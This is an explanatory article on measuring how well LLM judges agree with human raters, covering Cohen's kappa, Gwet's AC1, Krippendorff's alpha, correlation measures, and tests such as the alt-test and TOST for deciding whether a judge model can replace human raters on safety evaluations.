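Chance agreement is lowest when raters use all labels equally often and approaches 100% as they come to use one label for nearly every answer. Norman and colleagues also suggest that balanced labels raise chance agreement, which is incorrect. This matters for safety tests, where harmful answers may be rare. In the table below, three judges each agree with humans on 95% of 1,000 answers.

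| | Judge that flags nothing | Judge that flags 60 answers | Judge on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Hits | 0 | 30 | 475 |
| Misses | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| False alarms | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Safe answers passed | 950 | 920 | 475 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 95% | 89.6% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

For the judge that flags 60 answers, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.896, so kappa is 0.054 / 0.104, or 0.52. The judge that flags nothing has a kappa of 0, as does any rater who gives every item the same label while the other rater varies. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, one human annotator gave every item in some subsets the dominant label, and kappa was 0.000. If both raters use the same label for every item, chance agreement is 100% and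 kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

Kappa can reveal failures that percent agreement hides, such as a judge missing every harmful answer. But a low kappa doesn't always mean a worse judge, because kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are. A judge that correctly classifies 95% of harmful answers and 95% of safe ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half the answers are harmful and 0.63 if 5% are, although its percent agreement is 95% in both cases.

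*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives an example of this with human raters. Its three authors independently labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies. Their average pairwise agreement on whether a text was about commercial issues was 90%, and alpha was 0.37. Their agreement on whether a text was about the art of rulership was only 75%, but alpha was almost the same at 0.36. The figures imply that about 9% of the labels were positive in the commercial task and 26% in the rulership task.

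### Paradox or warning?

Many statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and some have proposed repairs. The best known is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives as:

p_e = Σ q_k(1 − q_k) / (K − 1)

K is the number of labels, and q_k is the average of the two raters' rates of using label k. With two labels, the chance term is 2q(1 − q). It never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks toward zero as the raters use one label for nearly every item, whereas kappa's chance term grows toward 1.

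Gwet's AC1 has become common in studies of language models as raters. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used it to compare a judge with human annotators because some tactics, such as apologies, were rare. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) used it because few documents are relevant to any given search. The argument for AC1 is that kappa implausibly assumes raters label cases at random even when the answer is obvious. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that Gwet instead assumes raters classify easy cases correctly and guess only on hard ones. Under that model, 95% agreement means that 10% of the cases were hard and the raters agreed on half of those by chance. The same paper shows that Gwet's formula is a biased estimate even if the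 model is right.

AC1 is 0.944 for the judge that flags 60 answers (q = 0.055, p_e = 0.104) and 0.947 for the judge that flags nothing, so the judge that misses every harmful answer scores slightly higher than the one that catches 30 of them. Gwet's model doesn't fit the judge that flags nothing, because that judge is failing on an entire category rather than guessing on hard cases.

Another correction, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, has the same weakness. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) uses it alongside kappa and AC1 and notes that it depends only on the observed agreement. With two labels it equals 2p_o − 1, which is percent agreement on a different scale, so it is 0.90 for all three judges in the table.

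Krippendorff argues in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* that when nearly all items have the same label, the data contain little information about whether raters can tell the categories apart. Suppose only 2 of 100 answers are harmful and the judge raises no false alarms. Kappa is 1 if the judge catches both, 0.66 if it catches one and 0 if it catches neither, while percent agreement only falls from 100% to 98%. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that with 100 texts and a rare category, changing one label can shift alpha sharply. On this view, the unstable coefficient correctly reflects the lack of information, and the remedy is to collect more harmful answers rather than change the formula.

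The warning also makes sense for the judge that is right about 95% of harmful answers and 95% of safe ones. On a balanced set, 95% of its alarms would be correct. On 2,000 answers of which 100 are harmful, it raises 95 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only half of its alarms are correct. Its kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.63 because its alarms are less trustworthy when harm is rare. The judge's ability hasn't changed, as those who call the drop a paradox point out, but how often the alarms are correct also matters to someone who has to act on them.

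Complaints about kappa and alpha have grown since 2013, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024). Auditors of a safety judge can avoid this dispute by reporting how many harmful answers the judge missed and how many of the answers it flagged were harmless. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which tested models on choosing papers for literature reviews, reports AC1 but also counts the relevant papers that each model wrongly excluded. The equivalent count for a safety judge, the number of harmful answers it missed, would immediately reveal a judge that flags nothing, while AC1 alone would not.

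### Giving credit for near misses

On a danger scale from 0 to 3, a judge that gives a 2 where a human gave a 3 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives a 0. Ordinary kappa treats the two mistakes alike. Weighted kappa doesn't:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij

Here o_ij is the share of items that the judge scored i and the human scored j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance, which is the judge's rate of giving i times the human's rate of giving j. The weight w_ij is the penalty for that disagreement. Linear weights use the distance |i − j|, so a three-point error gets three times the penalty of a one-point error. Quadratic weights use the distance squared, so it gets nine times the penalty.

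Krippendorff's alpha can do this too, by replacing the 0-or-1 disagreement with a distance. In Krippendorff's example with four observers, alpha rises from 0.743 for unordered labels to 0.815 for ranks and 0.849 when the distances between values are meaningful. It rises because three quarters of the disagreements were between neighbouring values. The jump from 0.42 to 0.60 in the survey study happened for the same reason. AC1 also has a weighted version, AC2, which *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends when most of a judge's scores are the same.

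Researchers choose the weights in weighted kappa, and these should reflect how much each kind of disagreement matters. If a study counts every answer scored 2 or more as dangerous, a judge that gives a 1 instead of a 2 changes the answer's label, but one that gives a 2 instead of a 3 does not. The standard linear and quadratic weights penalise both errors equally, so the study should also report agreement on the label it uses, dangerous or not dangerous.

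### Perfect correlation without agreement

Correlation coefficients measure whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores. There are three common ones.

- Pearson's r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. For judge scores x and human scores y with means x̄ and ȳ, it is Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).
- Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties among n items, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks.
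- Kendall's τ looks at every pair of items. It is the number of pairs that judge and human put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant adjusts for ties, which are common on short scales.

All of them ignore a constant difference between the raters. Suppose humans rate the danger of 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and give each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 25 answers, while the judge scores every answer one point higher.

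| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and tie-adjusted Kendall correlation | 1.00 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha with interval distances | 0.67 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.33 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.23 |
| Percent agreement | 0% |

Every correlation is perfect even though the judge never gives the right score. If a developer counts scores of 4 and above as harmful, the judge's scores will put 50% of the answers in that category instead of 25%. Quadratic weights also penalize the judge only lightly, because a one-point error is small compared with the errors expected by chance. For continuous scores, James describes a stricter alternative, the concordance correlation coefficient, which lowers Pearson's r when the two raters' means or spreads differ. In this example it is also 0.71. The simplest safeguard is to report the average difference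 between the judge's scores and the humans', which here is one point.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used both correlation and kappa to assess 54 judges that graded answers as wrong, partly right or right. In the first step, 36 judges reached the required Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three human raters. Only 27 of those also met a standard based on kappa. Although correlation can be badly misleading in principle, the four judges with the highest correlations in this study also had the four highest kappas, between 0.806 and 0.813.

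### What counts as high agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. Bedemariam and colleagues explain that researchers customarily treat Krippendorff's alpha values above 0.80 as strong agreement and values from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable.

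These cut-offs don't come from a calculation, and their practical meaning varies with the data. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to about 80% agreement, so a judge that disagrees with the human raters on nearly one answer in five has "substantial" agreement. An alpha of 0.80 allows disagreement on 10% of items if the labels are equally common, but on only 1.9% if one label makes up 5% of the total. The judge that scored every answer one point too high would have "substantial" agreement with quadratic weights, and its alpha would be right at the boundary of acceptable.

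Kappa also depends on the difficulty of the task. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a "moderate" kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and an "almost perfect" 0.88 on JudgeBench, where each question has an objectively correct choice. On MT-Bench, two humans agreed with each other only 63% of the time with ties included, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 if the three verdicts are equally common. A judge with a "moderate" kappa there agrees with humans about as well as a second person does. Kappa on MT-Bench also barely changes as models improve. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on it, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench.

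The Landis and Koch labels also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* compared clinicians on 1,170 decisions. One of them agreed with a senior colleague on 91% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.89. That agreement is "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1. An analyst could get a higher label by switching coefficients, so it is better to choose the coefficient before seeing the results.

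A better benchmark for a judge's agreement with human raters is usually how well humans agree with each other on the same items, using the same measure. But deciding whether a judge can replace a human rater requires a more formal test.

### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

All the examples so far concern item-level agreement, which is whether the judge and the human give the same verdict on each answer. A leaderboard depends on system-level agreement, which is whether they rank the chatbots in the same order. To measure it, researchers average each chatbot's scores separately for the judge and the humans, then correlate the two sets of averages, usually using Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ.

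A judge can rank systems almost exactly as humans do even when its agreement with them on individual items is low. Two of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested had low item-level agreement: a program that accepted any answer containing the reference text, with a pi of 0.64, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, with 0.66. Yet their rankings of the nine models had Spearman correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human ranking. In a ranking of nine, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's ρ from 1 to 0.98 and Kendall's τ to 0.94, so these rankings were almost identical to the human one. They matched it at least as closely as the rankings from the larger Llama judges, whose pi was about 0.88.

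A judge can still rank systems correctly if it makes errors at the same rates for each of them. Suppose 10% of chatbot A's answers and 20% of chatbot B's are harmful, and the judge flags 60% of harmful answers and 3% of safe ones. It will flag 8.7% of A's answers and 14.4% of B's. Both figures are too low and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 5.7, but the order is right. Now suppose B often adds legal warnings to its harmful answers, so the judge flags only 30% of them. It will then flag 8.4% of B's answers overall, which makes the more harmful chatbot look slightly safer. An item-level agreement coefficient calculated on both chatbots' answers combined may not reveal this, so researchers should also calculate the judge's error rates for each system separately.

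The near-perfect rankings were also easier to get right because the nine models differed widely in quality, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Systems of similar quality are harder to rank. A correlation across nine models also uses only nine data points, however many answers the judge graded.

### Which measure suits which verdict

| What the judge returns | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
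| One of two labels, both common | Cohen's kappa | Percent agreement and the table of counts |
| One of two labels, one of them rare | Precision and recall for the rare label | Kappa, with the number of rare cases |
| One of several unordered labels | Cohen's kappa | Which labels the judge confuses |
| A score on a short scale | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha | The average difference from human scores, and agreement at any cut-off |
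| A score on a continuous scale | Concordance correlation | Pearson's r and the average difference |
| A pairwise preference | Percent agreement, with and without ties | Kappa if ties are allowed |
| Scores that rank systems | Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ across systems | Each system's score from judge and humans |

If several people labelled the items and some labels are missing, Krippendorff's alpha is the natural choice for measuring how well they agree with each other. Measuring the judge's agreement with them requires a separate comparison.

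Chance correction adds the least for pairwise preferences. If researchers randomise the order of the two answers and don't allow ties, the correct choice comes first about half the time. As long as the judge has little order bias, chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is roughly 2p_o − 1, so it adds almost no information to percent agreement. Norman and colleagues randomised the order on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better choice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference labels on 95.6% of pairs. The formula gives a kappa of 0.91, and the measured value was 0.90. If ties are allowed, percent agreement depends heavily on whether researchers count them, as the MT-Bench results show.

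## How much agreement justifies replacing a human rater?

A judge model can reasonably replace a human rater if it agrees with the other raters about as well as that person does. Several statistical tests turn this standard into a yes-or-no decision. Passing one can be weaker evidence than it seems, because the result also depends on how well the humans agree with each other, how much leeway the test allows, and how many judges and prompts the researchers tried.

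Perfect agreement is the wrong target because human raters make mistakes too. Suppose two raters each label 90% of answers correctly, there are two possible labels, and the raters' mistakes are independent. The raters will then agree with each other on 82% of answers (0.9² + 0.1²), and a judge that never made a mistake would agree with each of them on 90%. To agree with a rater on every answer, a judge would have to repeat that rater's mistakes.

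The same level of agreement can also be poor on one task and excellent on another. An 85% rate of agreement with humans would be far below a person's rate on the trivia questions that Thakur and colleagues used, but far above a person's rate on MT-Bench with ties included.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with each human rater in turn. Their method, the alt-test, needs at least three raters who have labelled the same sample of answers. It has five steps:

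1. Leave out one rater, A. For each answer, calculate what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as A.
2. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as A's, and how often A's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is higher than A's figure minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
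4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The third step is a one-sided t-test with t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n). For each of the n answers, d is 1 if A is closer to the other raters, −1 if the judge is closer, and 0 if they tie. These values have mean d̄ and standard deviation s. A strongly negative t favours the judge. If raters give numerical scores, the test compares distances from the other raters' scores instead of matching labels.

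The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction in the fourth step limits the share of wins due to luck. With three raters, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the middle one with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. It finds the largest p-value that meets its own threshold, then counts that comparison and any with smaller p-values as wins.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for skilled raters (such as trained students) and 0.1 for crowd workers. The t-test needs at least 30 answers, and they found that 50 to 100 were enough in most cases, though an allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

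### A worked example

Suppose three trained raters and a judge model each label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or harmful. The raters all agree on 76 answers, and the judge disagrees with them on 10 of those. On the other 24, two raters outvote the third. Rater A is outvoted on 12 answers, B on 8 and C on 4. The judge sides with the majority on 10 of A's 12, 6 of B's 8 and 2 of C's 4.

With three raters and two labels, most comparisons between the judge and A are ties. The judge agrees with B and C more than A does in 10 cases, where B and C give the same label, A gives the other, and the judge matches B and C. A agrees with them more in another 10, where all three humans give the same label and the judge gives the other.

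| Rater left out | Judge closer | Rater closer | Ties | p-value with allowance 0.15 | p-value with allowance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.0006 | 0.014 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 84 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 88 | 0.021 | 0.28 |

With the recommended allowance of 0.15, all three p-values meet their thresholds, so the judge beats every rater. With an allowance of 0.10, it beats none of them. At that allowance, the p-value for A is below the usual 0.05 but not below the corrected threshold of 0.009.

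The judge passed every test, but that doesn't mean it was as good as the humans. These were non-inferiority tests, in which a pass means the judge is unlikely to be worse than the raters by more than the allowance. In every test, the person the judge would replace was closer to the other raters at least as often as the judge was. On average, the judge agreed with a human on 80% of answers, while two humans agreed on 84%.

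Ties cause a more serious problem when harmful answers are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 answers are harmful and all three raters label every answer correctly. A judge that labels every answer safe ties on 95 answers and loses on 5. It trails each rater by only 5 points, so it passes even with an allowance of 0.10. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and suggest weighting each answer in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is. The 5 harmful answers then count as much as the 95 safe ones, and the judge trails by 50 points and fails. Anyone using the alt-test on a safety judge should use the weighted version.

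### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how many passed with a plain prompt. Two of the datasets contain images, which only four of the models could process.

| Task | Human raters | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
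| Comparing chatbots (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
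| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. When the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt, two models also passed on SummEval, on average over repeated samples of three raters and 100 items. MT-Bench was then the only dataset where no model could replace a rater.

The failure on MT-Bench is surprising, because GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time and two humans agreed with each other 66% of the time. But the dataset had only 120 comparisons, with about two raters for each, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with. The sample may have been too small to show that the models were good enough.

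Results also varied within a dataset. All the models passed on questions about the colour of skin lesions but did poorly on questions about their shape. On the SummEval question about factual consistency, only Mistral 7B passed, largely because it gave the top score about as often as the humans, who gave it 89% of the time. Researchers should therefore test each question separately and check that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

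The choice of allowance strongly affects whether a judge passes. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of the models, and nearly all of them failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3. The recommended values are most lenient when the judge would replace experts, because experts are expensive. But a researcher might want a stricter standard for a safety test, where an expert may notice a danger that other people miss. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one factor to consider.

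### Failing to find a difference doesn't prove equivalence

A simpler approach is to accept the judge if its agreement with humans isn't significantly different from the humans' agreement with each other, but a worse judge is more likely to pass this test when the sample is small. Suppose two humans agree on 84% of 50 answers, and the judge agrees with a human on 76% of another 50. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 24 points worse for the judge to 8 points better. With 1,000 answers in each group, the same 8-point gap would be clearly significant.

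An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, so the researcher has to show that the difference is small. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as 5 points in either direction. The usual method, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), then runs one test against each end of that margin. With only 50 answers per group, a judge would fail because the data couldn't rule out a difference as large as the margin.

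In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of human raters, then replace each human in turn with the model and recalculate it. They repeat this on hundreds of random resamples of the items and use two one-sided tests (TOST) to check whether the average alpha of the mixed groups is close enough to that of the all-human group.

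The model passed the equivalence test on MovieLens 100K, a collection of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on fact-checking data from PolitiFact (p = 0.155). He and colleagues conclude that it was indistinguishable from a human on the first task but not on the second. The first conclusion follows from the test, but the second doesn't, because failing to establish equivalence isn't evidence that the model differed from the humans.

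Equivalence also isn't always desirable. In the example with three raters who are each right 90% of the time, alpha is 0.64 if both labels are equally common. Replacing one of them with a judge that makes no mistakes would raise alpha to 0.75. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 would reject this judge because the increase is larger than the margin.

Alpha for a whole group can also be high even when the judge is bad, especially if the group is large. If a judge that flips coins replaces one of three raters who always agree, alpha falls from 1 to about 0.33. With ten raters, it falls only to about 0.80. The same margin can therefore be much more lenient for a large group than for a small one.

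### A test for raters who labelled different items

The alt-test and the swap test both require the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by swapping labels instead of people. The test draws a random sample of items, picks three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's label. It compares alpha before and after the replacement, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

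The test allows alpha to fall by 10% of its distance from 1. If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so alpha may drop to 0.56. The judge passes if the fall stays within the margin in at least 95% of the resamples. For larger groups, the margin shrinks in proportion to the number of labels per item. Unlike TOST, the test doesn't penalise a judge for raising agreement.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated raters whose accuracy they controlled. With 200 items, judges that were more accurate than the humans passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. They also tried it on photographs with known labels, which human raters labeled correctly 94% of the time on average. The test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is the best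 evidence that such a test can pick out accurate judges, although it comes from an objective task on which humans rarely make mistakes.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets each and found that replacing a human was justified in fewer than half of the real cases. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 pairs of model and dataset passed. Choosing the best prompt for each pair raised this to 95. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best model lowered it to 0.61.

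### A z-score from three people

Han and colleagues used a different standard in their comparison of 54 judges. Three experts had rated each of 1,994 answers, and Cohen's kappa between two experts averaged 0.801. The researchers calculated each judge's average kappa with the three experts and converted it to a z-score:

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ_human is the mean kappa of the human pairs and σ_human is their standard deviation. Han and colleagues called 23 judges "human-like" because their z-scores were between −1 and 1, and another 4 "super-consistent" because theirs were above 1. They suggest that the super-consistent judges might be either more reliable than humans or insensitive to complexity. The first explanation is plausible, since a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the humans should agree with each human more often than the humans agree with each other.

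The estimate of σ_human is weak because three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three kappas, and each person contributes to two of them. Even if the kappas were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to nearly 8 times the calculated value. The highest z-score in the study, 1.45, could then be anything from about 0.2 to 2.3, so the line between "human-like" and "super-consistent" is not well supported.

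A judge also passes the z-score test more easily when the human kappas vary more. If the three human kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with a kappa of 0.75 has a z-score of about −6. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the same judge has a z-score of about −0.6 and counts as human-like, although the human average is still 0.80.

The published scores don't quite fit the stated human baseline of 0.801. GPT-4.1 has a kappa of 0.792, which is below that baseline, but its z-score is +0.41. The scores imply a human mean of about 0.78. Han and colleagues explain that the human average varies with the judge in the group, but their formula uses only pairs of humans, which should give the same average for every judge. The categories also depend on the cutoff. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 makes 29 judges human-like and none super-consistent.

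The kappas themselves are more informative. The best judge models had kappas slightly above 0.80 with the three experts, about the same as the experts had with each other. But three people are too few to show how much experts in general differ.

### When the humans agree poorly

All these methods compare the judge with the humans who happened to label the data, so poor agreement among those humans can set a low standard. The study by Nakamura and two colleagues shows how much this matters in 14 political science tasks. The three researchers and 13 models labelled the same texts, and the researchers split the tasks into two groups by how well the humans agreed. The table gives the average alphas, leaving out Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model.

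| | Human with human | Model with human |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the tasks with lower agreement, all 12 models agreed with the humans better than the humans agreed with each other, but that standard was very low. With two equally common labels, an alpha of 0.28 means that two people agree on about 64% of texts, compared with 50% for coin flips. On one task, identifying emotive rhetoric, the human alpha was −0.02, so a judge that chose labels at random would have agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other.

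Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models and humans are "observationally equivalent", meaning that their labels show similar patterns of agreement. Their main comparison doesn't set a margin for equivalence, so it shows similar averages but doesn't rule out differences that might matter. The three authors also didn't train together or discuss difficult cases. The researchers chose this so that humans and models would have the same instructions, and they say a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

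Other results also suggest that the models resemble human coders. In the group with higher agreement, when two humans gave a text the same label, the models matched the third human about 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the third human's label decided the majority, and the models matched it 66% of the time. The models also disagreed with each other much more on those texts. Given the same instructions, 165 crowd workers agreed with the three humans less than the models did.

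Low agreement among human raters can make the alt-test easier or harder for a judge to pass. In simulations, Calderon and colleagues found that a judge of fixed quality passed more easily against less reliable raters. But when the judge and the raters became less reliable together, the judge needed more items to pass, because noisy labels make any comparison less certain. They recommend always reporting how well the raters agree, and using an allowance of 0.1 or less if agreement is poor.

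Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when the human alpha is below 0.2. A minimum is needed because a judge that labels at random can pass when human agreement is very low. If such a judge uses each label as often as the humans do, only one of the three pairs in the mixed group still has any real agreement, so alpha falls to about a third of its original value. For a human alpha of 0.60, that is a fall of 0.40, well over the margin of 0.04. For a human alpha of 0.10, the fall is only 0.07, which is within the margin of 0.09. In the paper's simulations, random judges never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but began to pass below that.

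It is better to improve the human labels before testing the judge. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the humans (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Matching people at that level is much stronger evidence that a judge can apply the category. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the new instructions than with the old ones, which showed that they were weak judges.

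### The best of 200 attempts

Human raters also agreed poorly on much of the data in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), a study of essay scoring. The data consisted of 631 answers by German students of economics, medicine and related subjects, which two to five trained raters had assessed. The researchers tried 15 open-weight models with many prompts on 103 criteria, such as whether an answer reached a clear conclusion.

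For 91 of the 103 criteria (88%), at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one of the human raters without lowering Krippendorff's alpha. For 90 criteria, at least one combination passed the alt-test with an allowance of 0.15. Success was less common across all the combinations, where 14.6% of swaps kept alpha at least as high as before and 42% of combinations passed the alt-test. The alt-test's pass rate was higher at least partly because it has an allowance, whereas a swap failed if it lowered alpha at all.

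The researchers tried an average of about 200 swaps per criterion. If each had a 2% chance of preserving alpha by luck, and the attempts were independent, 98% of criteria would have at least one success. Many attempts used the same models or similar prompts, so they were far from independent, and luck can't explain the results this easily. But the best of 200 attempts will usually look better than it would on new essays. Baumartz and colleagues describe their results as best cases and recommend checking the model against human ratings for each task and criterion. A fair check would choose the model and prompt on one set of essays and test them on another.

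Which human the model replaces also matters. Replacing a rater who often disagrees with the others can raise alpha even if the model is mediocre, but Baumartz and colleagues point out that this rater may have been the only one who was right. In economics, only 5 of 31 criteria reached even a tentatively acceptable level of human agreement. On one of the others, whether an essay about energy saving reached a conclusion, alpha was 0.035. Baumartz and colleagues note that models could match the humans more easily where human agreement was low.

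### Replacing one rater or all of them

The tests measure whether a judge can replace one member of a group of raters, but developers usually want it to replace the whole group. That is a higher standard because several raters can correct each other's mistakes. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time. A judge as accurate as one of them would pass a fair test, but replacing all three with it would raise the error rate from 2.8% to 10%.

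Like percent agreement, the alt-test doesn't account for the direction of a judge's mistakes. In the worked example, the judge contradicted all three humans on 10 answers. The result is the same whether it called 5 safe answers harmful and 5 harmful answers safe, or called 10 harmful answers safe.

Baumartz and colleagues also tried replacing two humans at once. In the main experiment, which excludes some extra tests on one essay topic, alpha didn't fall on 89 criteria when one human was replaced and on 93 when two were. This increase doesn't justify replacing more people, because alpha then included the agreement between the two models, which tended to agree with each other more than the humans did. In some cases only one human was left in the group.

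## What if the human raters disagree or are wrong?

Tests of whether a judge model can replace a human rater treat the human labels as the standard, so their results depend on why the raters disagree. A careless rater might skim the monitoring-app answer, see the legal warning and miss the advice on hiding the app. A rater without technical knowledge might read that advice but not know whether it would work. Another might understand the whole answer and still call it safe, because such advice is easy to find and so gives little material help.

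The remedy depends on why the raters disagree or are wrong. Careless mistakes are mostly random, so a majority vote removes many of them. Raters who lack expertise tend to make the same mistake, so a vote among them confirms it. If raters disagree because two labels are both defensible, researchers have to write a more precise rule or record the disagreement.

### Consistent raters can measure the wrong thing

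High agreement among raters suggests that they were careful, but it doesn't show that they measured the right quality. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used the SummEval data, where three experts and five crowd workers rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Scores from one judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'.

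The crowd workers largely agreed with each other. Each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the system that wrote a summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The crowd ratings varied with the news article instead, so they would be useless for ranking the 16 systems, even with a better judge. As Narayanan moved from the smallest Qwen2.5 model up to the 32B version, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05.

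This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. Narayanan therefore can't tell whether expertise or procedure caused the difference between the groups.

Raters can also notice the same qualities in two answers and still disagree about which answer is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven people compare pairs of answers, both overall and on attributes such as clarity or detail. On 21 pairs where judge models had disagreed, two people agreed on the better answer 58% of the time and on the attributes 93% of the time. The researchers hand-picked these pairs, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Judge models showed the same pattern on a much larger set, except on factual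 accuracy. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more harmful 92% of the time but on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. So some disagreements that look like differences in taste are partly about facts.

### Six raters against four

Suppose six of ten raters call the monitoring-app answer harmful and the other four call it safe. The majority label is "harmful", so a judge that returns SAFE gets the same penalty as if all ten had called it harmful.

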